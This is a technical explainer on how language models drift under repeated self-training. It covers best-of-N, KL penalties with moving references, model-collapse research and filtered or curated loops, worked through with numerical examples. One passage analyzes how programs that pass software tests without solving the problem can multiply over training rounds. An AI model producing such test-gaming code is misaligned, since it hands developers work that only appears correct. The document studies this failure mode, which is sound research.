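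Developers cannot find the total drift by adding up the steps. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous round's model. Three of these steps sum to 1.91 nats, but the final model is 3.17 nats from the base model. At least for small changes, KL divergence behaves more like a squared distance than a distance, so the total divergence after several steps in the same direction is larger than the sum of the divergences for each step.

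Three rounds of best-of-4 take 12 samples per training example, whereas best-of-64 takes 64, which is why Sessa and colleagues use the rule. They tested it on news summaries, using a language model already trained to summarize and a reward model to score the results. Single-round versions with N = 4, 8 and 16 eventually stopped gaining reward, and those with smaller N stopped sooner. The repeated versions, which drew two or four samples and updated the reference every 1,000 training steps, kept gaining reward and moving away from the starting model. In a later experiment on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, a refined best-of-2 version drifted at a roughly constant rate, as the formula suggests.

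### When best-of-N stops

Several papers used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is very accurate if every output is rare. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for best-of-64 is at most 0.008 nats. But if the model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

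The problem with two valid routes has the same ceiling. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, with ties broken at random, repeated best-of-4 raises the share of right answers from 10% to 34%, then 81%, then 99.9%. The drift after each round is 0.22, 1.42 and 2.29 nats, and it can never pass 2.30, the drift that the pass/fail filter produced in one round. The ratio between the two routes stays at four to one throughout. Best-of-N on a right-or-wrong score therefore approaches the same result as the pass/fail filter, but takes more rounds.

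In general, the ceiling is the logarithm of one over the base model's total probability for the top-scoring outputs. With an answer check, this is usually a few nats. A reward model can give almost every output a different score, so there may be only one top-scoring text, and the ceiling is then the logarithm of one over that text's probability. Suppose the text is 200 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of 1/e on average, about 37%. The ceiling is then 200 nats, and best-of-4 would take about 145 exact rounds to reach it. Long before that, the model would be producing outputs that the reward model overrates.

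Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, proved where the process ends if it runs forever. Without anything to pull it back, the model ends up producing only top-scoring outputs. They also analyzed a version that mixes the base model back in every round by multiplying powers of the three models' probabilities:

new model ∝ (best-of-n)^α₁ · (current model)^α₂ · (base model)^(1 − α₁ − α₂)

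With this mixing, the loop can settle much closer to the base model if the pull toward it is strong enough. If n = 4, scores are continuous and the exponents are 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3, the model settles at the distribution produced by best-of-2 sampling from the base model, a drift of 0.19 nats however many rounds follow. By the same calculation, with exponents of 2/9, 4/9 and 1/3, the model does not settle anywhere short of the top of the ranking.

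### A penalty toward the previous model loosens with every round

As noted earlier, the target under a KL penalty is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). If the reference is fixed at the base model, this target is the same in every round, and repeating the round achieves nothing. If the reference is the previous round's model, each round multiplies by exp(reward/β) again. After K rounds,

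trained model ∝ base model · exp(K · reward/β)

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that the rounds add up when training is exact (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as answer checks). K rounds with KL penalty β are then equivalent to one round from the base model with penalty β/K. For example, five rounds at β = 1 let the model move as far from the base model as a single round at β = 0.2.

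Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer, initially 1 to 99, by e (about 2.72). The acceptance rate rises from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60% over the first five rounds, and reaches 99.6% after ten. If the penalty had been measured against the base model in every round, the acceptance rate would have stayed at 2.7% after the first.

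After five rounds, this model has drifted 2.09 nats from the pretrained model. No single round moved it more than 0.12 nats from the previous model, and the five steps sum to only 0.31 nats. A developer who logged only the divergence between successive models would see small updates and miss most of the drift.

As in the earlier cases, total drift is bounded, because the model approaches the base model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. With a right-or-wrong reward, the drift can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and the right answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other. With a moving reference, β affects how fast the model approaches the restricted base model, but not where it ends up.

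Graded rewards compound even without a penalty. Singh and colleagues multiply the current model's probabilities by the reward in each round, so K exact rounds multiply the base model's probabilities by the reward to the power K. In the 47 + 38 example, the grader gave full reward to proper carrying and half to lucky answers, so the ratio between them doubles each round. It starts at 4:1 and reaches 8:1 after one round, 32:1 after three and 128:1 after five. Raising rewards of 0 and 1 to a power leaves them unchanged, so a pass/fail filter changes the model only in the first round.

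Best-of-N fits the same pattern. Sessa and colleagues show that it is the best possible model under a KL penalty with weight β = 1/(N − 1) if the reward is essentially the logarithm of an output's rank. Three rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-64, a drift of 3.17 nats, because each round ranks outputs against the newest model's samples, so the same score earns a lower rank as the model improves. If the ranks stayed fixed at their base-model values, the three rounds would equal best-of-10, a drift of 1.40 nats.

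### Rare successes and impossible ones

All of these formulas multiply the base model's probabilities, so under exact training, an output with zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after any number of rounds.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, gives every token some positive probability. A language model can therefore, in principle, produce any finite output that the rules of generation allow. It is more useful to distinguish outputs that developers can expect to see in a realistic number of samples from those they can't. Training can move outputs from either group to the other.

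If a solution has a probability of one in a trillion, 28 exact rounds at β = 1 would raise it above 50%. In a real loop, the model would have to produce the solution before the filter could select it, which would take about a trillion samples in the first round. Truncated sampling reduces the probability of some solutions to exactly zero. Singh and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so any solution that needed a token outside the top 40 could not enter their training data in that round.

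Refreshing the sampler helps find solutions that the base model produces only rarely. On the problem with a 1% acceptance rate, 40 samples from the base model give a 33% chance of at least one right answer. If developers instead draw eight samples in each of five rounds, and the acceptance rate rises as in the example above, the chance is 99.7%. Shu and colleagues prove that refreshed sampling always gives a higher chance than the same number of samples from the base model, as long as the base model has some chance of success and right answers receive a higher reward than wrong ones.

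The proof assumes that each round reaches its exact target, and on a single problem the result depends mostly on this assumption. At a 1% acceptance rate, the first eight samples contain no right answer 92% of the time. A model trained only on that problem would then have nothing to learn from, and its acceptance rate would stay at 1%. In a real loop the rate can still rise, but only through successes on similar problems. Shu and colleagues allow for this gap in their guarantee, which weakens by however far the real sampler falls short of the exact one.

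In their experiments, refreshing the sampler raised the best scores by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and programming tests. These were single runs, and the refreshed and one-batch versions had different sampling budgets. Singh and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which three rounds beat one triple-sized batch by 1.6 points. Both gains are much smaller than the example suggests. One likely reason is that most of these models already solved many of the problems, which left fewer rare successes to find.

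Extra training on a stored batch of solutions can make the model fit them more closely, but it cannot replace new samples, because it adds no solutions to the batch.

### Why real loops keep moving

If fine-tuning exactly reproduced the filtered distribution, one round of pass/fail filtering would bring accuracy to 100% on every training problem the model had some chance of solving. Singh and colleagues instead saw training accuracy rise roughly in a straight line over several rounds. This is partly because ordinary fine-tuning falls short of the filtered distribution, so later rounds move the model closer to it. But several other causes would keep changing the model even after it had learned to pass every time.

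**Sampling temperature.** Sampling at a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution further in every round. Suppose the model in the first example chooses between the standard and odd routes with a single token, and developers sample at temperature 0.7. After three rounds, the standard route makes up 98.3% of correct solutions and the odd route 1.7%, rather than 80% and 20%, even though the filter hasn't rejected any solution for being odd.

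This loss barely shows up in the usual drift measure, KL(trained‖base), which is 2.46 nats after the three rounds, against 2.30 for an exact filter. The odd route is about as common as it was in the base model, where it made up 2% of outputs, so it adds almost nothing to the KL. A developer would have to look at the mix of correct solutions to notice the loss.

Shu and colleagues point out that any change to how developers draw samples also changes the model they are aiming for, unless they reweight the samples to compensate. In the example, weighting each solution by its probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability at temperature 0.7 would restore the split of 80% and 20%. STaR, ReST and ReST-EM make no such correction.

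Capping the number of solutions kept per problem changes how much weight each problem gets in training. Under exact training this wouldn't matter, since the model could match every problem's target separately. A real network can't match them all exactly, so the weights affect which problems it fits best. The weights also change from round to round as the model improves, even if the filter and the problems stay the same. With 32 samples per problem and a cap of 10, a problem with a 10% acceptance rate supplies about three examples. Once its rate passes about a third, it usually supplies ten, the same as the easiest problems.

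**Newly solved problems.** A problem with no passing samples contributes nothing to a round. In one analysis by Singh and colleagues, the model had produced at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of their 7,500 competition problems. If a problem has an acceptance rate of 0.5%, 32 samples include a success about 15% of the time. If training on other problems raises the rate to 5%, the chance rises to 81%. Once a sample passes, the problem enters the training data and moves the model in a new direction. Problems that enter in later rounds tend to have the most drift to add, because always passing a problem requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/a) from the base model, where a is the base model's acceptance rate. At a rate of 0.5%, this is 5.3 nats.

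The proof that a pass/fail filter acts only once treats each prompt separately. A real network shares weights across prompts, so it may learn a general habit more easily than it learns exactly which outputs pass on which problem. Suppose it uses the standard route 80% of the time and an odd route 20% on every problem, and that the standard route works on 90% of problems and the odd one on 60%. Filtering then multiplies the ratio of standard to odd solutions by 1.5. If the network learns only the new ratio, the odd route's share falls to 14%, then 10%, then 7% over three rounds, even on problems where only the odd route works. The pass/fail filter then acts like a graded reward, with each route's success rate as its grade, so its effect compounds over rounds.

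Some solutions reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. An exact filter would keep these at a fixed share of the passing outputs, but when the model's habits are shared across problems, that share can shrink or grow. Blind guessing on a five-option test passes only a fifth of the time, so it should lose ground to sound reasoning that passes more often. A flawed method that passes more often than sound reasoning should gain ground.

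Suppose 1% of a model's programs pass the software tests without solving the problem, and these fakes always pass, while genuine attempts pass half the time. If the model learned to match the passing programs exactly, the share of fakes would rise to about 2% and stay there. If it instead learned only how often to use each approach, and its genuine attempts got no more reliable, the ratio of fake to genuine solutions would double every round. Fakes would then make up 24% of its programs after five rounds and 91% after ten. Real loops probably fall between these two cases, since training usually makes genuine attempts more reliable too. Still, a small flaw in the filter can have a small effect in one round and a very large one after ten.

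Training itself also introduces errors, because each round fits its target imperfectly and the next round samples from the result. Shu and colleagues prove a performance bound in which these errors add up over the rounds. Finite samples also add noise, which can eliminate rare outputs by chance and is central to research on model collapse.

**Other prompts.** Training also changes how a model behaves on prompts outside the loop. Singh and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics, and the models improved on grade-school word problems that were not in the training set. One of them also did better than its base model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers found no major losses on any of the tasks. These test scores show that behavior changed on untrained prompts, but they don't measure how far the output distribution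 moved. The formulas don't limit that distance either, because an acceptance rate on the training problems puts no limit on drift on prompts where the filter was never applied.

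## What do model-collapse results show about training without a filter?

A language model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs can drift and lose variety by chance alone. With exact training and unlimited samples this wouldn't happen, because each round would reproduce the current model. Real rounds use a finite sample, so outputs the model could produce can be missing from the next round's training data by chance. Much of the research on model collapse studies these losses. It provides a baseline for self-training by showing the drift that would occur even without a filter.

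### Losing variety by chance

Take one prompt. Suppose each round draws n outputs from the current model, and the next model gives every output exactly its share of that sample. Let D be the chance that two outputs drawn from the same model differ. Drawing two outputs from the new model amounts to picking twice from the n samples. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same sample, and the outputs are identical. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability D. So

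expected D after a round = (1 − 1/n) · D before it.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove an equivalent formula for a simple next-token model. With n = 100, variety shrinks by 1% per round and halves in about 69 rounds. It halves in about seven rounds with n = 10 and in about 6,900 with n = 10,000.

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs, rare outputs disappear first. Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that an output with probability p is missing from n samples with probability (1 − p)^n. In a sample of 100, an output with a probability of 10% is almost never missing, one at 1% is missing 37% of the time, and one at 0.1% is missing 90% of the time. A model that only reproduces its sample can't recover a missing output.

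This process isn't biased against rare outputs. Riis shows that an output's expected share stays the same from round to round, because some rare outputs become more common by luck. Population geneticists call the process Wright–Fisher drift. It ends when only one output is left, and each output's chance of being the one left equals its initial probability. If a model uses a standard route 80% of the time and an odd route 20%, one loop in five will end up using only the odd route.

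A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can take a long time to forget common ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By the paper's formula, a word that occurs once in a large dataset has a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of training, and a word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance.

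Here n is the number of samples per context, which is often small even in a huge dataset, so Seddik and colleagues expect variety in any single context to disappear fairly quickly. If a self-trained model learned each problem separately, ReST-EM's cap of ten examples per problem would halve the variety in about seven rounds, and STaR's single example would eliminate it in one. But problems share the model's weights, so a route missing from one problem's sample can survive through examples from others.

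### The Gaussian version

The same thing happens to a Gaussian, or bell curve. In each round, draw n numbers from the current curve, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define the next curve. Suresh and colleagues write the recursion as

new mean = old mean + a random error with variance (old variance)/n

new variance = old variance · χ²/(n − 1),

where χ² is a sum of n − 1 squared draws from a standard Gaussian. The factor multiplying the variance is 1 on average, so the expected variance never changes. But the variance in a single run still goes to zero with probability one. Multiplication is the reason: a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100 the typical variance halves in about 68 rounds, close to the figure for discrete outputs.

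Meanwhile the mean wanders, at first by about a tenth of a standard deviation per round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders, not because the tails are lost.

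In a single run, the mean eventually settles because its steps shrink along with the variance. The average over runs still grows because of rare runs in which the variance grew. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens earlier results of this kind from statements about averages to statements about nearly every run.

The random shift in the mean matters as much for drift as the loss of variance. A model can move away from its base in a direction that no developer intended and no filter favored, and a measure of variety wouldn't detect this.

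### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In the early stage the model loses rare content, and in the late stage it barely resembles the original and often has much less variety.

They tested this on OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave them an artificial dataset the size of the original. They fine-tuned the next model on it, again starting from pretrained weights. They ran each experiment five times, and their published samples go up to round nine.

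Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when no original data is kept in training. This could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the published curves as rising, falling back, and levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model, which fits a rise from 20 to 28. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, they saw only minor degradation. But that condition also used ten passes over the data rather than five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

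More of the outputs were text to which the first model would have given a high probability, but there was also a new long tail of text that it would never have produced. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the round-nine model listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Penalizing repetition made matters worse, doubling perplexity. Chance loss of rare outputs can't explain the new tail, because resampling adds no new outputs. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Neural networks give some probability to outputs absent from their training data, so they lose variety more slowly than under pure resampling, but they also keep producing spurious outputs.

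The result is hard to compare with the theory because the prompts brought human text into every round and the model generated text by beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it favors common text, much as sampling at a low temperature does.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, removed both. Le fine-tuned OPT-125m from its pretrained weights in each of ten rounds, sampled at temperature 1, and used no human prompts. Perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102. The training data kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% predicted for pure resampling. The same formula was almost exact for a simple model that only counts three-word sequences. It predicted that 20% of the rare words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* would remain after 12 rounds, and the model kept 20%. Le suggests that OPT kept more than predicted because its pretrained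 weights resupply rare words in every round. If so, restarting from the base model limits drift even if all the training text comes from the latest model.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old training data with keeping it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, whose simple children's stories, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stood in for real data. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size. The next model, also trained from scratch, learned either from the new dataset alone or from all the datasets so far, including the original. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, in nats per token.

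| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, accumulate | Fourth model, replace | Tenth model, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the data but generated a larger dataset each time. The fourth model's loss was then 2.18, down from 2.39 but still well above the first model's 1.82. In the low-temperature run, three rounds of replacement more than tripled the loss. Self-training loops may face the same risk, since they often sample below temperature 1.

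They also proved a result for linear regression, in which each model fits a linear function to data labeled by the previous model, with fresh noise added. Let E be the first model's error. After n models,

- replacing gives an error of n · E
- accumulating gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E, which never exceeds π²/6 · E, or about 1.64 · E.

If each round's data replace the previous round's, each round's noise adds in full to the earlier noise. If the data accumulate, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds only E/i² to the squared error. After 100 models, the squared error is 100 times E with replacement and 1.63 times E with accumulation. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic datasets gives about 5.2 times E, and the error still grows without limit as more models are trained.

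But accumulating data doesn't always preserve variety. In the same paper, image models that did so slowly got worse, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

### Rising correctness, falling variety

A model can become more accurate as it collapses. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". They sampled 10,000 new expressions from it at temperature 0.8, trained a new model on them without checking them, and repeated this for 50 rounds.

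The share of true expressions fell by about 20% at first, then climbed to 100% by round six. Variety fell throughout, but the number of distinct expressions did not show this early on because it held steady for about ten rounds while the expressions became more alike. It then dropped to about 400 by round 15 and below ten by round 21, and from round 39 the model produced a single expression.

The self-training loop amplified whatever was common and did not teach the model logic. When the starting expressions were all false, the outputs became entirely false. When the starting expressions were an even mixture of true and false, one of five runs shifted quickly to true expressions, one quickly to false and one slowly to true, while two stayed balanced over ten rounds.

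Chance loss alone would have been far too slow to cause this. With 10,000 samples, pure resampling of whole expressions takes about 6,900 rounds to halve the variety. The sampling temperature of 0.8 is a more likely cause, because it multiplies the log-odds between any two tokens by 1.25 in every round, or by about 6,000 over 39 rounds.

Other ways of handling the data slowed the loss. Over 50 rounds, variety fell by 68% when a tenth of the dataset was new each round, by 30% when every past round contributed equally, and by 22% when the dataset kept growing and a tenth of each addition was fresh original data. Briesch and colleagues expect variety to reach zero eventually in all three cases, though each result comes from a single run of a very small model.

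### Eight definitions and the replies

Whether these experiments show collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. The other five are variance falling to zero, a change in how much extra data helps, whole groups of data vanishing or blurring together, rare data vanishing, and invented data appearing. Linear regression on accumulated data collapses if any rise in error counts, but not if the error must grow without limit. The researchers who ran the OPT-125m experiment had their own test, by which the model collapsed because it produced text that the original model never would. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it did not collapse by three of the other definitions.

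They argue more broadly that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all earlier data after each round, which companies don't do when they pretrain models on the web. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper.) They still take the loss of rare data seriously. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) partly supports them with larger experiments. One round of pretraining on rephrased text mixed with natural text didn't degrade performance, but textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those in collapse papers.

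This defense is weaker for self-training. Schaeffer and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that each round's samples are discarded in pretraining, but discarding them is standard practice in self-training methods such as STaR and ReST-EM.

Later papers have disputed other points. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what a single run will almost surely do, rather than by average error over many hypothetical runs, because a developer usually gets only one. Le questions whether fresh human data will remain available, since people increasingly ask a model instead of finding things out and writing them down.

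In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) study a simple next-token model in which a fixed share of each round's data comes fresh from the true source. With 100 samples per round, the long-run squared error is 100 times the first model's with no fresh data, about 5 times with 10% fresh data, and 1.3 times with 50%. They also prove that a round with no fresh information can't improve the estimate.

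Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the question to groups of models that train on each other's outputs. They say a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. This depends on whether the models that feed into it get their data, directly or through other models, from a stable source. A frozen model counts as a stable source, so a frozen base model that keeps supplying data could stabilize a self-training loop, although it would also stabilize the loop around its own errors.

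### One model, one dataset, no filter

All of these experiments use small models or simple formulas. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test on a modern 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers took prompts from Tulu 3, a broad set of chat and instruction-following tasks, sampled the model's replies at temperature 1, and fine-tuned the same model on those replies without a filter. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following, fell at every practical learning rate above zero.

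This is surprising, because the replies followed the model's own distribution. Training raises the probability of each sampled reply at the expense of others, but if every reply appears as often as the model produces it, these changes cancel out and the expected update is zero.

Thinking Machines suggests that finite batches may explain the fall in score. If a model begins half its replies with a greeting, a batch of 64 replies will typically have about four more or four fewer greetings than the expected 32, and training on that batch makes greetings slightly more or less likely. After a few such updates, the model no longer matches the version that wrote the dataset, so it is in effect training on another model's text, and errors can build up over long replies. Lowering the learning rate during training kept the score from falling indefinitely, but the score didn't recover before training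 ended.

The batch-noise explanation is plausible but unproven. The fixed dataset should also pull the model back toward the version that generated it, so the noise must outweigh that pull for the explanation to hold. The result is important for self-training because it occurred without a second round, a low temperature or a bad filter. A loop that fine-tunes on filtered samples has the same batch noise, in addition to any effect of the filter. However, the result comes from only one type of training on one kind of prompt.

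### Which assumptions hold in STaR-like loops

The strongest collapse results rely on four assumptions, and only one of them clearly describes STaR and its relatives.

| Assumption | Does it hold in STaR-like loops? |
|---|---|
| No outside information enters | No. The filter adds information, and people usually write the problems |
| Each round's data replace the last | Yes in STaR and ReST-EM. ReST also keeps human data, and V-STaR accumulates |
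| Each round trains a new model from scratch | No. Training starts from the base model or the previous round's model |
| The loop runs for many rounds | Usually not. Published loops often run for three, and STaR ran for 16 on addition |

Starting from pretrained weights probably slows the loss, as in Le's experiment with OPT-125m. Continuing from the previous round's weights can also preserve knowledge. When Le trained models on fictional facts, those that started from their predecessor's weights kept more of them, as long as the facts didn't change. But models trained this way would also carry over damage like that in the Thinking Machines test.

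Limiting self-training to a few rounds may not keep drift small, because the slow rates in the theory assume that developers sample faithfully from the model, and neither ReST-EM nor STaR does. Reinforcement learning also draws new samples at every step, so a long run resamples thousands of times, although each step changes the model only slightly.

The filter is the biggest departure from the theory, but it adds information only about what it checks. An answer check doesn't distinguish between two valid routes to a solution, so the resampling calculation still applies to the solutions that pass. Suppose the split between the standard and odd routes is again 80/20, and each round trains on ten random correct solutions. The odd route is missing from a given round's examples 11% of the time, and over three rounds the expected variety falls by 27%, even if accuracy is perfect throughout.

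## What changes in theory when every round is filtered?

When every round is filtered, theory can often predict where a self-training loop ends. Without a filter, chance decides which outputs survive, so two runs from the same base model can end in different places. In some idealized settings, a model trained with filtering reflects only what the filter rewards after enough rounds. In others, the base model still determines which of the top-scoring outputs the final model produces, and in what proportions.

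### Choosing among K samples

The image generator Midjourney offers users four pictures for each request, and they pick one to enlarge. Some of the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, where later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this loop. In each round the current model produces K samples, and a user picks sample i with probability

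exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)),

where rᵢ is the sample's reward. The next model then learns the distribution of the picks. A lower-scoring sample sometimes wins, so this selection is softer than best-of-N.

Each round multiplies an output's probability by K times its chance of beating K − 1 other samples. That chance can't exceed one, so no output becomes more than K times as probable in a single round.

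Let w stand for exp(reward), and let w_max be its highest value among the base model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

average w after a round ≥ average w before it + (K − 1)/K · (variance of w)/w_max.

Suppose half of the outputs have w = 3, the other half have w = 1, and users choose between two. The average w is 2 and its variance is 1, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 2.17 after one round. The actual average is 2.25, because 62.5% of the picks have w = 3. The gain depends on variance because choosing between equally good outputs doesn't raise the average. As the model concentrates on high-scoring outputs, the variance falls to zero and the gains stop.

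If the base model has some chance of producing an output with the highest reward, the loop converges to the base model restricted to those outputs. An exact pass/fail filter would get there in one round. In the earlier problem, the base model reaches the right answer by a standard route 8% of the time and by an odd one 2% of the time. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the limit is again 80% standard and 20% odd. K affects only how fast the loop converges. With K = 2, the share of right answers is 47% after five rounds and 92% after ten. With a very large K, it is 94% after five.

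When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward), up to rescaling. After t rounds, the model is therefore the one that reward training from the base model would produce with a KL penalty coefficient of 1/t. This is a case of the moving-reference result described earlier, except that nobody computes a reward or sets a penalty. The model is trained only on the outputs users picked, without scores or rejected samples.

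These results assume unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution, so they leave out the chance losses that cause collapse without a filter. They also depend on exact ties in reward. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory to users with varied and inconsistent tastes, and prove that a small change in the rewards can completely change the limit. For example, if the standard route's reward rises from 1 to 1.01, the odd route eventually disappears. With a large K, the ratio of standard to odd takes 100 rounds to go from 4:1 to about 11:1, while a reward gap of 0.5 would take it to 49:1 in five rounds. The base model's proportions therefore survive many rounds only among outputs that the filter scores almost equally.

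### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also study loops that add reference data in every round, either real data or samples from the initial model. Let λ be the weight of the picked samples relative to the reference data, so that reference data make up 1/(1 + λ) of the mixture. If the loop starts from the reference distribution and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

KL(trained‖reference) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

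With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, two-thirds of the data are reference data and the drift never exceeds 0.69 nats.

To see why, let M be the largest factor by which any output is more probable than in the reference. Picking at most doubles an output's probability, and the picks make up a third of the mixture, so the next M is at most 2/3 + 1/3 · 2M. Starting from M = 1, this bound rises to 1.33, 1.56 and 1.70, approaching 2. No output becomes more than twice as probable as in the reference, so the logarithm of that ratio is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

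Actual drift can be far below the bound. In the example where half of the outputs have w = 3, mixing in reference data keeps their share from rising above 56%, a drift of less than 0.01 nats. Without it, the share would approach 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average w stays above its starting level, but in this example most of the possible improvement is lost.

The condition on λ is strict, requiring a reference share above 1 − 1/K, which is 75% for a choice among four samples and 95% for a choice among 20. Zhao and colleagues show that above this threshold, the loop converges to a single end point at a geometric rate, and small changes in the rewards move that end point only slightly.

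A smaller share of reference data still limits drift measured in the other direction, as KL(reference‖trained). If 10% of every round's data come from the reference, a model that matches its training distribution exactly gives each output at least a tenth of its reference probability, so ordinary outputs may become much rarer but don't vanish. This divergence therefore can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for any K and any number of rounds.

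### A filter on confidence

A filter can change features of the output that it never measures directly. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and the filter kept 2,500 for further training. The filter used rewards from a separate classifier that labeled 92.39% of test images correctly.

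When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds, as the theory predicts. The researchers then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its most likely class for each image. This reward isn't designed to favor any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose steadily, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal.

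When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before leveling off. At that ratio, the theorem's limit on divergence applies only to choices between two samples. The experiment kept one image in 20, which suggests that it compared more than two at a time, so the theorem probably doesn't cover it. The researchers plotted single runs, but three repeats showed little variation.

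### When the verifier is biased

In the K-choice model, the reward is correct by definition, since it stands for whatever users prefer. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, instead study the case where there is a true answer and the verifier (the person or model that judges the outputs) is somewhat wrong about it. They use linear regression, where the model estimates a set of coefficients from noisy data. In each round, the model generates new data from its current estimate. The verifier accepts the points close enough to its own estimate of the coefficients, and the model is refitted to those points.

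A simpler version with a single number illustrates the process. Suppose the true value is 0.3, the model's first estimate is 2, and the verifier believes the value is 0. The model generates numbers scattered around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts those between −1 and 1, and their average becomes the next estimate. With unlimited samples, the results are:

| Round | Estimate | Error |
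|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.30 |

The biased verifier greatly improves the estimate at first, then pulls it past the truth toward the verifier's own belief. Yi and colleagues prove that this also happens in regression. Apart from sampling noise, the distance from the estimate to the verifier's belief shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit over the rounds, the estimate converges to that belief. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. The original data affect only the starting point, and their influence shrinks to zero over the rounds.

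This result is the clearest support for the idea that the filter replaces the data, but it depends on how the model learns. After the first round, a more flexible model that can reproduce any distribution would generate exactly the numbers that the verifier had accepted. All of them would pass again, so the average would stay at 0.49 forever, and their distribution would still reflect the original estimate of 2. The regression model instead always generates a full bell curve around its estimate. Some of its numbers therefore fall outside the accepted range in every round, and each rejection pulls the estimate further toward the verifier's belief.

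Language models probably fall somewhere between the two, since they learn general habits as well as which answers pass on each problem.

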